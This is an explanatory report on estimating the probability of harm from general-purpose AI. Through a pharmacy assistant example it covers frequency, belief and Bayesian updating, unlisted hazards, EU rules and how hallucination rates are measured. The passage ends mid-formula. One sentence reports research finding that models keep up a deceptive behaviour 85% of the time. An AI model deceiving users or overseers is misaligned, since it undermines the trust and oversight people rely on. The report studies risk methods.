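# Probability estimates for risks from general-purpose AI: methods and limits

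## What a stated chance of an AI harm means

A probability estimate for an AI risk gives the chance of a particular harm when people use an AI system. Developers, buyers, regulators and insurers ask for such estimates, mostly for general-purpose AI, meaning models or systems that can do many kinds of task and that people use in settings the developer did not specify. For example, a hypothetical pharmacy owner is considering buying an assistant, built on a general-purpose model, that answers questions about medicines. In a test on 1,000 questions about adults, the assistant gave 12 false answers, none of them severely harmful. The pharmacy expects 50,000 questions a year. One in five will be about a child, but the test included no questions about children.

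The owner asks how likely a false answer is here. (Engineers call these answers hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact.) Dividing 12 by 1,000 gives a rate of 1.2%, or 600 false answers a year over 50,000 questions. But 120 of those 600 come from applying the adult rate to 10,000 questions about children, and nobody has measured a rate for children. The figure also counts a false answer about whether to take a tablet with food the same as one about an infant's dose.

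### Three questions

Risk analysts split the owner's question into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the whole list of answers to these questions, with a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage on each line. The paper uses "hazard" for a source of danger, however likely the harm is. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. In the pharmacy, the assistant's tendency to make things up is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on what customers ask and whether a pharmacist reads the answer before the customer does.

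For the pharmacy the list might begin like this:

| What can go wrong | How likely, going by the test | How bad |
|---|---|---|
| False answer about an adult, no severe harm | 12 in 1,000 answers | Confusion, a wasted trip, a mild side effect |
| False answer about an adult, severe harm | 0 in 1,000 answers | Hospital admission or death |
| False answer about a child | No data | Anything from trivial to fatal |

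Kaplan and Garrick object to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence, and prefer "probability and consequence", which keeps both visible. Multiplying gives 100 euros for both a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a million euros and a certain loss of 100 euros, yet hardly anyone would treat the two alike. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) take the same view of reactor risk. Their 2016 background paper, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describes results as a spectrum of outcomes, each with its own distribution of frequencies, and rules out reducing them to one figure.

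### Outcomes, events and the sum rule

The middle question, how likely, needs some vocabulary. An outcome is one complete way that a trial can turn out. An event is the thing to which one attaches a probability. In the mathematics it is a set of outcomes; in practice it also needs a unit and a time span, as in "a false answer, per question, during the first year". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the usual axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933:

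- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
- P(Ω) = 1, where Ω is the set of all possible outcomes.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both happen.

If a list of outcomes is exhaustive (one of them must happen) and exclusive (no two can happen together), their probabilities sum to one. A fair die, for example, has six outcomes at 1/6 each. If two events overlap, the chance of at least one happening is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability of the overlap. On a die, "odd" and "less than 4" share the faces 1 and 3, so the chance of at least one is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6.

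The 1,000 test answers can be sorted into true, false without severe harm, and false with severe harm, with shares of 0.988, 0.012 and 0. These shares sum to one, but they would do so even if the list of categories were incomplete. For example, the assistant might sometimes give a correct answer to a different question from the one the customer meant. Graders with no category for such answers would have marked them "true", and the shares would still have summed to one. Whether every probability therefore presupposes a complete list is a separate dispute. The probability axioms also don't specify how to obtain the individual numbers, since any non-negative numbers that sum to one satisfy them.

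### Frequency and degree of belief

"1.2% of answers" is a frequency, the share of trials in which something happened. Anyone with the test records can recount it. A frequency always describes a class of cases, which philosophers call a reference class, and a single case belongs to many such classes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether one counts him among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. Similarly, a question about cough syrup for a four-year-old is about both medicine and a child, but the owner has a frequency only for a class that does not include that question.

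An observed frequency is also not quite the same as a probability. A fair coin can land heads in nine of ten tosses. If frequency and probability were the same, no sensible buyer would accept the result that the assistant had zero chance of causing severe harm just because the test found no cases.

"A 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050" cannot be a frequency of this sort, because only one history will lead up to 2050. The frequency of catastrophe in that history will be either 0 or 1, just as it is for heads in a single coin toss. Some frequentists appeal instead to imaginary endless repetitions, which nobody can observe. Richard von Mises, who defined probability through such endless sequences, therefore held that a "probability of death" for one particular person has no meaning.

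The sentence about 2050 does make sense as a degree of belief, meaning how confident the speaker is, given what the speaker knows. Kaplan and Garrick give such a number a public meaning by using a basket of well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, from which someone draws one blindfolded. Everyone agrees to call their confidence that the number will be 632 or less "probability 0.632". A forecaster who puts catastrophe by 2050 at 2% is then as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 20 or less.

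A person's degree of belief in an event can also be defined as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays one euro if the event happens. The sum rule then applies to opinions as well as counts. Suppose someone pays 3 cents for a ticket on "the next answer is false" and 99 cents for a ticket on "the next answer is true". Exactly one ticket will pay, so they have spent €1.02 to receive €1 and lose 2 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bets are an awkward measure for catastrophes because the winner may be unable to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who placed a bet at the 1999 solar eclipse that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. One fix is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not they would place the bet.

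Two people can both obey the sum rule and still disagree. Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, hold that two rational people with identical evidence must assign identical probabilities. More permissive subjectivists deny this and accept any opinions that satisfy the axioms and change properly as evidence comes in. The dispute is somewhat academic for AI catastrophe, because two forecasters hardly ever have identical evidence. One may say 2% and another 20% without either making an arithmetic mistake, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

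The owner's question involves both readings. Next year's share of false answers at the pharmacy is a frequency that staff could count when the year is over. Nobody knows it yet, so a statement about it now is a belief about a frequency, which Kaplan and Garrick call "probability of frequency". With a coin, one can give the chance of heads on the next toss as a single number, but a belief about the share of heads in the next 10,000 tosses is a curve over the possible shares. "I am 90% sure that fewer than 2% of answers about adults will be false" has this second form. It gives the owner more information than "1.2%" alone because it includes how confident the speaker is.

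### Randomness and ignorance

A statement like that involves two kinds of uncertainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Uncertainty about which side will land face up is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from variation in the process itself (*alea* is Latin for the rolling of dice). Uncertainty about what is on the three unseen sides is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge.

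Suppose a person can see three sides of a six-sided die, and one of them has a star. The long-run frequency of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on whether the hidden sides have zero, one, two or three stars. The person might reasonably guess 1/3, because one in three of the visible sides has a star. Someone who had inspected all six sides and counted two stars would also answer 1/3, though the first person could learn a great deal by turning the die over and the second has nothing left to learn about it. Lohn proposes reporting a pair of numbers, called belief and plausibility, alongside or instead of the single probability.

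Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on how one models the situation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's complete physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the aleatoric uncertainty would become epistemic. Similarly, the assistant's owner may treat its errors about adults as chance events with a rate of 1.2%, but an engineer who discovered that most of the 12 errors involved interactions between two drugs would stop calling them chance.

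The big gap for the pharmacy is the error rate for children, and it is epistemic. Lohn argues that for catastrophes from AI, ignorance outweighs randomness altogether. He contrasts them with cyber intrusions, which are common enough for analysts to keep statistics. He notes that researchers have found that models maintain a deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but experts still do not know when a model would engage in deception or how society would respond. He concludes that probability is often the wrong tool for such questions. Kaplan and Garrick reached the opposite conclusion, writing that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

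This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because much of Lohn's objection is to single numbers, and Kaplan and Garrick would not offer one either. They would draw a probability curve over possible frequencies. The two positions still differ when nobody has good grounds for choosing one curve over another.

### Why people ask for numbers, and what EU law requires

People ask for numbers because they have decisions to make. The owner has to weigh the assistant's errors against the cost of another pharmacist, or compare them with those of a rival product that gave 20 false answers on the same test. An insurer has to set a premium. Kaplan and Garrick say that no risk is acceptable by itself. A rational person accepts a risk only along with the benefits of the option that carries it, and needs some idea of the risk's size to weigh it against those benefits.

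Governments need the same thing if they want duties to increase with risk. So far they have been more willing to demand it than to explain how to produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, makes this point about the EU's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the safety commitments that AI developers made at the Seoul summit.

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines "the probability of an occurrence of harm" with "the severity of that harm". Lawmakers did not change this wording when they amended the Act in 2026. The definition covers two of the three questions, likelihood and consequences. The Act addresses the third, what can go wrong, through a separate duty to identify risks.

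Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have the heaviest duties. They must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which are, roughly, risks that are specific to the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. The pharmacy's owner has no such duty, but the company that supplies the underlying model may. If so, it can show compliance by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission released in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

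That chapter contains the duty to estimate. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 3.4, signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. They have wide freedom in how they express the result. A risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution will do, and so will any other adequate format, whether quantitative, qualitative or in between. The drafters' examples are:

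- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" against "impact: high";
- a matrix in figures, with a range of percentages against a range of damage in euros.

A provider can therefore meet the measure without giving a single figure, and even the drafters' numerical example uses ranges. The provider reports the estimate to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, with a justification and its assumptions about how people will use the model. The decision to sell the model need not depend on the estimate. Signatories judge acceptability mainly by tiers that they define by the model's capabilities, and they may add risk estimates to those tiers. As CSET (2025) pointed out, providers also choose how much risk is acceptable, though they must set the criteria in advance. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the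 code for giving too little guidance on turning such requirements into working procedures.

The chapter acknowledges two difficulties with any such estimate. Its recital on precaution mentions risks for which the scientific data are too few or too poor for a complete assessment. An appendix gives an explicitly non-exhaustive list of sources of systemic risk, including the tendency to "hallucinate".

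The owner has too little data about a known hazard, which is that the assistant may give false answers about children. The owner does not know how often this happens, but could find out by asking another thousand test questions. More testing may not reveal a hazard that is missing from the list. Suppose that in March the vendor replaces the model behind the assistant with a newer one, and that nobody at the pharmacy had considered that vendors do this. A larger test in January, with questions about children included, would have given the owner a better figure for the old model but no warning about the new one.

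## Whether a probability needs a complete list of hazards

If any list of hazards can miss something, as the owner's would have missed the change of model, it is tempting to conclude that nobody can give a probability of harm at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A probability is a number attached to part of a space of possible outcomes.
2. To attach such numbers, someone must be able to list what the space contains.
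3. Nobody can list the harms that general-purpose AI might cause.
4. So nobody can give a probability of harm from general-purpose AI.

We can call this the closed-list argument. People who use it tend to defend premise 3, which is plausible. They often leave premise 2 unstated, and it is true of only some probabilities.

### The argument as applied to AI

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning" when nobody can settle what the possible outcomes are, as with advanced AI. They contrast AI with medicines. A regulator may worry that a new drug damages the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it costs, so the regulator only has to find out how often it happens at a given dose. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting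 systems needed to count such harms. With AI, they argue, many harms have not happened and nobody has imagined them. An earlier paper on extreme risks called it difficult to anticipate every route to disaster, but Carpenter and colleagues consider it "impossible".

Carpenter and colleagues build on two older ideas. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. The pharmacy's error rate for children is an example until someone tests it. Under what John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty" (2020), people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. The owner was in that position about the vendor's new model. Carpenter and colleagues hold that advanced AI involves both kinds of uncertainty, and that solving the first would not solve the second.

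Carpenter and colleagues support premise 2 with a probability textbook by Patrick Billingsley, which assumes countable additivity, the extension of the sum rule to infinite sequences of events. They infer that the events must be distinct and describable, and that the assumption fails if nobody can enumerate the outcomes or describe them precisely enough. They acknowledge in a footnote that not all theorists accept Billingsley's formulation, citing Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as betting prices and required the sum rule only for finitely many events.

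One can resist the inference that a probability needs a complete list of hazards without siding with de Finetti. Consider a space with just two outcomes, "this answer contains a false claim" and "it does not". Its four events are the first outcome, the second, either and neither. With so few events, countable additivity requires only the ordinary sum rule, which 1.2% and 98.8% satisfy. Billingsley's mathematics requires someone to describe the space, but the description can be as coarse as one likes. Carpenter and colleagues' own remedy relies on this. To widen the list of known catastrophes, they would have insurance underwriters put a probability on one detailed story at a time, while other catastrophes remain unimagined.

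### Events that need no list of causes

An event either happens or does not, whatever its cause. The assistant may give a false answer because it invented a fact, relied on an old leaflet, misread the question or failed in a way that engineers have not yet named. All of these count towards the 12 false answers in 1,000. The graders needed a rule for recognising a false claim, but not an explanation of its cause.

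Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, makes a related point in a comment on *G.A. Barnard* (2017), a post on her blog Error Statistics. She argues that an experiment that rules out an effect of a certain size also rules out every theory that predicts such an effect, including theories nobody has thought of. Similarly, a good test that rules out an error rate above 3% for questions about adults also rules out every mechanism that would have pushed the rate in that test above 3%. It doesn't rule out mechanisms that were absent from the test, such as the model that arrived in March.

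The negation must cover every case in which the event doesn't happen, though. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of asking for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Californium might turn straight to vapour, or soften gradually like glass, so a list of temperatures covers every possibility only if there is a melting point. Sorting answers into "true" and "false" has the same defect if graders have nowhere to put a correct answer to the wrong question. Sorting them into "graded false" and "not graded false" avoids it, although the second category may include unexpected kinds of answer.

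So the closed-list argument fails as a general argument. It still applies to several of the numbers that people most want.

### Sums over hazards, and "any serious harm"

Suppose the owner builds up the chance of at least one severe injury in the first year from its parts. She puts 3% on a wrong dose for a child, 1% on a missed interaction between an adult's medicines and 0.5% on an answer that delays urgent care. Ignoring the small overlaps, the total is 4.5%. The full sum has another term:

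P(severe injury) = P(injury from a listed hazard) + P(injury only from something unlisted)

The last term cannot be negative, so if her three figures are right, the total is at least 4.5%. She can treat 4.5% as an estimate of the total only if the list is complete or she has some figure for the remainder. A low total may mean that the product is safe or that the list leaves out hazards.

"Any serious harm" poses a different problem because the event may have no fixed boundary. Staff could recognise "a customer goes into hospital, and the doctor attributes it to an answer from the assistant" whatever the cause, so that event needs no list of hazards. But suppose "serious harm" means whatever the owner would count as serious, and a year later she learns that the vendor has been selling customers' questions to an insurer. She had not thought of this as a possible harm, and now she counts it,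 so her January figure for "any serious harm" did not cover the event that she now means by those words. Two developers who each report a 1% chance of serious harm may likewise be talking about different events. A developer can avoid this by fixing the outcome in advance, but the estimate will then leave out harms that the definition doesn't mention.

### Updating on evidence

The list also matters when people use evidence to judge between explanations. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H₁ after evidence E:

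P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) ÷ [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(E | H₂) + … + P(Hₖ) × P(E | Hₖ)]

P(H₁) is the prior, the probability before the evidence. P(E | H₁) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing this evidence if H₁ is true. The left side is the posterior. Salmon (1990) stresses in *The Appraisal of Theories* that the hypotheses in the denominator must be exclusive and exhaustive. Rival theories are usually incompatible, but they seldom cover every possibility.

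The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed completing the list with a "catchall", the hypothesis that none of the others is true. Doctors use a similar hypothesis, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example "the symptoms are caused by some unknown disease". When researchers identify a new disease, it becomes a separate hypothesis, and the catchall then covers only the diseases that are still unknown.

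Suppose the pharmacy's staff check 100 answers from the first month and find five false ones. The owner considers two explanations that seemed equally probable before the check. Under "bad luck", the error rate is still 1.2%. Under "children", questions about children have raised the overall rate to 3%. If errors occur independently, the chance of exactly five in 100 is 0.6% under "bad luck" and 10.1% under "children". With only these two hypotheses, the posterior probability of "children" is 0.101 ÷ (0.101 + 0.006), or 94%.

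Now she adds "something else" with a prior of 10%, leaving 45% for each of the others. To apply the theorem she needs the chance of five false answers if "something else" is true. Here is what different values would give:

| Chance of the evidence on "something else" | Posterior: children | Posterior: bad luck | Posterior: something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 10% | 78% | 5% | 17% |
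| 50% | 46% | 3% | 51% |
| 100% | 31% | 2% | 67% |

The owner has no good way to choose a row. "Something else" might include a new model with a 5% error rate, which would make five errors in 100 fairly unsurprising, and any number of other explanations that would make them almost impossible. Salmon calls the likelihood on the catch-all "utterly intractable" in science, because knowing it would require predicting the future history of science. The 10% prior has no better basis. Shimony himself advised against giving the catch-all a number.

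*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of how badly an incomplete list of explanations can mislead. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish is infected 1% of the time in a careful kitchen and 20% of the time in a careless one. All five tests are positive. If the two kinds of kitchen were equally probable at first, a careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as a careful one. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she had given contamination a prior probability of one in a thousand, its probability would now be 86%, and that of a careless kitchen would be 14% instead of nearly 100%.

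Part of the calculation is still usable. In every row of the pharmacy table, "children" is about 17 times as probable as "bad luck" (before rounding), because both posteriors have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other. Salmon therefore recommends comparing theories in pairs. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest either leaving the catch-all's prior and likelihood as unknown symbols or stating every probability on the condition that one of the listed hypotheses is true. Both methods preserve the ratios. The ratio helps the owner decide whether to investigate children's questions before blaming chance, but it doesn't establish how sure she should be that a filter for those questions would solve the problem.

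### Savage, Barnard and Lindley on "something else"

Statisticians and decision theorists have long known about this difficulty. Savage's theory of rational choice, published in 1954, is still the standard one in economics. It assumes that a person knows every possible act and every possible consequence of each, and is unsure only about which state of the world is true (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021, *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*). Savage did not think anyone really has such knowledge. He called the simplified set of states that people work with a "small world", and admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possibility.

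In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician George Barnard objected to Savage that probabilities sum to one only if all the possibilities have been taken into account, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else". He granted that the chance of the data given "something else" would be vague, but thought the probability of "something else" itself was usually very small. Barnard asked what the chance of heads was for a penny, given "something else". Nobody could say, so adding "something else" to the list did not help.

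Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, thought Barnard's objection was a distraction. He said a posterior gives the probabilities of the hypotheses suggested so far, on the condition that there are no others. If someone arrives tomorrow with a brilliant new hypothesis, "of course we bring it in". Since all probabilities are conditional on something, he saw no reason to complain about this condition. Barnard answered that people want to compare probabilities from different studies. If two studies each give a probability of one third, but on different assumptions, nobody is obliged to act the same way in both cases. Egon Pearson, also present, suggested that the Bayesians knew at the start that their probabilities were conditional but forgot this when they reached the answer.

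Barnard's complaint matters more to someone comparing products, though Lindley was right about the logic. If one vendor reports a 1% chance of severe harm after considering five hazards and another reports 2% after considering forty, each figure may be correct given the hazards that vendor considered, but a buyer would be foolish to choose the first vendor because its figure is lower.

In his reply, Savage said the catch-all is workable provided that one can believe in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. One can believe that about a coin, but it is much harder to see what would support the same belief about a new kind of AI system.

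### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to doubt that people can list every possibility, at least in science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the ones they accepted. If past scientists missed serious alternatives, present ones are probably missing some too. Votsis, reviewing the book, describes this as a challenge to scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true.

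He criticizes eliminative inference, in which one rules out all the rival explanations and accepts the one that is left. This works only if the true explanation was among the candidates. Wenmackers and Romeijn note that Pierre Duhem raised the same worry in 1906, when he asked whether light had to be either particles or waves just because physicists had thought of nothing else. Salmon observes that both nineteenth-century theories of light turned out to have insurmountable problems.

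Safety testing can involve eliminative inference. A developer lists the ways a model might cause a catastrophe, tests for each, finds none and concludes that the model is safe. Carpenter and colleagues point out that such tests cover only the hazards, prompts and settings that the evaluators thought of. Stanford's history suggests that capable people working in good faith will leave some of these out.

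It is uncertain how far this history carries over, because it concerns fundamental theories, and Stanford accepts that people can usually think of the relevant alternatives in everyday life. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a paper on his argument, objects that it is unclear to which fields the problem applies. A medicines assistant is probably closer to the everyday case. Pharmacists already know most of the ways bad advice injures people, even if they don't know all the ways software comes to give it. The argument is stronger for systems with abilities that nobody has dealt with before. Even there, it gives a reason not to set the catch-all close to zero but doesn't supply a number. Statistical estimators of what a sample has missed can sometimes give more guidance.

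### What to do when the list grows

The owner eventually hears that vendors replace their models, and she has to revise her probabilities. Philosophers and economists call this discovery of a new possibility awareness growth. It differs from ordinary learning, in which people can use Bayes' theorem to shift their confidence among possibilities they already had in mind. The theorem cannot be used to raise the probability of a possibility that was left out of the calculation.

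In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in a decision without further reflection or evidence. On this definition, someone who has never heard of model updates and someone who has merely forgotten about them are both unaware. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways in which awareness grows. Expansion adds a possibility that is incompatible with the old ones, as when a tenant who has considered only whether her rent will rise or stay the same realises that the landlord could sell the flat. Refinement splits each old possibility into finer ones, as when she then realises that interest rates matter too.

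The best-known rule for such cases is due to Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. The two economists propose that the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same:

P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B)

Here P is the person's probability before the discovery, P⁺ is their probability after it, and A and B are two old possibilities that cannot both be true. Suppose the owner thinks that the main cause of the next false answer will be an invented fact (60%), an old leaflet (30%) or a misread question (10%). She then learns that a change of model can also introduce errors, and gives this new cause a probability of 20%. Under the rule, the probabilities of the old causes fall to 48%, 24% and 8%, which keeps them in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1.

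The rule covers new acts, new consequences and new links between familiar ones. One of Karni and Vierø's examples of a new link is relevant to the design of safeguards. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors were familiar with both the bowls and yellow fever, but they did not know that mosquitoes bred in the water and carried the disease.

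Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of the newly discovered events, so the owner's 20% has to come from somewhere else. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply the prior either. This is a fair defence, but it is little help to the owner, who mostly wants to know about the new hazard. Chakravarty and colleagues show that if one assumes the results of different acts are independent and knows the probabilities of the newly discovered results, one can work out the rest of the new distribution. They also mention an experiment by other researchers whose findings fit the ratio rule.

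However, the rule has counterexamples if it is taken as a general requirement of rationality. In one from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. As an illustration, suppose you were 80% sure of an affair and gave 20% to their being just friends. You now think it 50% probable that they are planning a party, in which case they are just friends. The probability of an affair falls to 40%, and that of friendship rises to 60% (the 50% from the party plus half of the original 20%). The ratio of affair to friendship has changed from 4:1 to 2:3, although you have done nothing irrational.

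In an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, which Steele and Stefánsson also discuss, you toss a fair ten pence piece. You believe that every ten pence piece has a lion on the tails side, so you give 50% each to heads and tails, and also 50% to lion because you think it is the same outcome as tails. You then become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If heads must keep its 1 to 1 ratio with both tails and lion, then tails and lion must stay equally probable, so Stonehenge gets a probability of zero.

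A defender of the rule can say that in such cases you first become aware of the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as an artificial way to save the rule, since no separate evidence prompts the second step. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since extended the original model so that a discovery can also rule out states that previously seemed possible.

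Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule of this conservative kind exists. The ratio between two old probabilities stays the same when the discovery is irrelevant to comparing them. Learning that the landlord may sell the flat, for example, needn't affect how you compare noisy neighbours with quiet ones. But a newly discovered AI hazard will often be relevant to the old ones. If the owner learns that the vendor changes models, she has reason to rethink the relative chances of invented facts and misread questions, and perhaps the whole table, because models differ in how often they make each error.

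Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic about preparing for surprises. People can expect to become aware of something without knowing what it will be, as when they go to a film festival hoping to discover new directors. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that novelty and complexity are good reasons to expect this, and give radical technological change as a prime example. They doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other possibility. A more modest placeholder, "something relevant that I may have left out", can be given a rough probability and a rough value. It can also change a decision, since a person may turn down an option that looks good on the listed possibilities because of what the placeholder might contain. If three of the owner's last ten software purchases brought a problem she had not considered, she has at least some basis for estimating the probability.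 A developer releasing a model with unprecedented abilities has no comparable record to use.

### Coherent numbers and informative numbers

A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this and still answer the closed-list argument. If a probability is a degree of belief, a person can have one about any event she understands, however many unknown routes lead to it. The question "Will the pharmacy stop using the assistant within a year, for any reason?" allows any cause, but it has a clear answer when the year ends. For these two probabilities to be coherent, someone who gives 10% to "yes" only has to give 90% to "no".

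Such forecasts can also be scored. One common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast that the pharmacy will drop the assistant scores 0.01 if the pharmacy keeps it and 0.81 if it doesn't. A 40% forecast scores 0.16 and 0.36. Over many questions, a forecaster who regularly allows too little for unforeseen causes will score worse than one who allows for them properly, even if neither has listed the causes.

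The rejoinder is that someone who knows nothing about pharmacies or AI can also give coherent probabilities. A forecast's value comes from its connection with evidence. A good record gives some reason to trust a forecaster, but only on questions like those in the record. Her scores on hundreds of one-year questions about products and companies help in judging her next forecast of that kind. They help much less in judging her 2% probability of a catastrophe by 2050, and the result of that forecast may come too late to be useful.

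The Bayesian reply therefore defeats the claim that no probability is possible, while leaving open whether a particular one deserves any weight. The answer depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | What it presupposes | Do AI cases meet this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a described event | "1.2% of test answers about adults were false" | A rule for recognising the event and a sample; no list of causes | Often, for the kinds of input tested |
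| Degree of belief in a described event, whatever the cause | "10% that the pharmacy drops the assistant this year" | A clear event and coherence; to be informative, also relevant evidence or a record on similar questions | Often for ordinary products over short periods; rarely for catastrophes |
| Comparison of two explanations | "Children's questions are 17 times as probable a cause as bad luck" | Both priors, and the chance of the evidence on each explanation; no catch-all | Sometimes, if both explanations are precise |
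| Posterior for one explanation | "94% that children's questions are the cause" | A closed list, or a prior and likelihood for the catch-all | Seldom, outside narrow and well-understood faults |
| Sum over hazards | "4.5% chance of a severe injury this year" | A closed list, or a figure for the remainder | Seldom; otherwise a floor, if the parts are right |
| Figure conditional on a list | "1%, if nothing outside these five hazards occurs" | A published list; for comparisons, the same list | Yes, if the developer states the condition |
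| "Any serious harm" | "1% chance of any serious harm" | A test of seriousness that doesn't change as people discover new harms | Yes for outcomes such as hospital admission; no if the wording is left open |

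## Defining the event and measuring its rate in tests

A frequency needs no list of causes, but whoever measures it has to settle exactly what to count. "The chance of hallucination" leaves that open. Suppose that each of the assistant's answers makes five factual claims, and that each of the 12 false answers in the test contains one false claim. Suppose also that a conversation has three answers and that a regular customer asks ten questions a year. If errors occur independently, the same test result gives all of these figures:

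| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| A given claim is false | 0.24% |
| A given answer contains a false claim | 1.2% |
| A conversation contains at least one false answer | 3.6% |
| A regular customer gets at least one false answer in a year | 11% |
| The pharmacy gives at least one false answer in a year | Practically 100% |

A vendor could quote the first row and a critic the last, and both would be right.

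### Claims, answers and refusals

Published hallucination rates use different units too. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives two rates for each of four models. With o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major error. With GPT-4o the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%, so the two rates rank these models differently. o3 made about nine claims per response, and if its errors had been independent, roughly 70% of responses would have contained at least one error. The chart's figure is far lower because it counts only major errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in responses to hard questions.

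A model can also improve its rate per claim by making fewer and vaguer claims. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of long conversations, therefore checks a fixed sample of five claims from each response where possible. For computer code, it judges whole responses instead, since a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same response.

A measured hallucination rate also depends on which claims are counted as false. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) classified 85,022 claims as supported (77,293), hallucinated (5,540) or unverifiable (2,189). The hallucination rate is 6.5% if the unverifiable claims are not counted as hallucinations and 9.1% if they are. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), on assistants that look up legal texts before they answer, reports a normal version of each rate, which counts claims that the reference answer does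 not support, and a strict version, which counts only claims that the reference answer contradicts.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the rule. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), people flagged hallucinations in their own conversations with an assistant, while outside annotators flagged them in conversations between software agents and the assistant. The human conversations had significantly more flagged hallucinations. The paper's explanation is that people asked for finer details, such as specific weather forecasts, but the different judges may account for some of the gap. At the pharmacy, customers usually can't tell when an answer about a dose is wrong, so a count of their complaints would be far lower than a pharmacist's count of wrong answers.

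Then there are the questions that a model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column here divides the wrong answers by the questions that the model did answer:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
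| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

The newer model is wrong about a third as often as the older one per question asked, but the difference is much smaller per answer given. The rate per question is more useful to someone who wants to know how many false statements will reach customers, and the rate per answer is more useful to a customer deciding whether to trust an answer.

### From one answer to a year

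To go from a single answer to many, one works out the chance that nothing goes wrong and subtracts it from one. If each answer has the same chance p of a failure and the failures are independent, then for n answers

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

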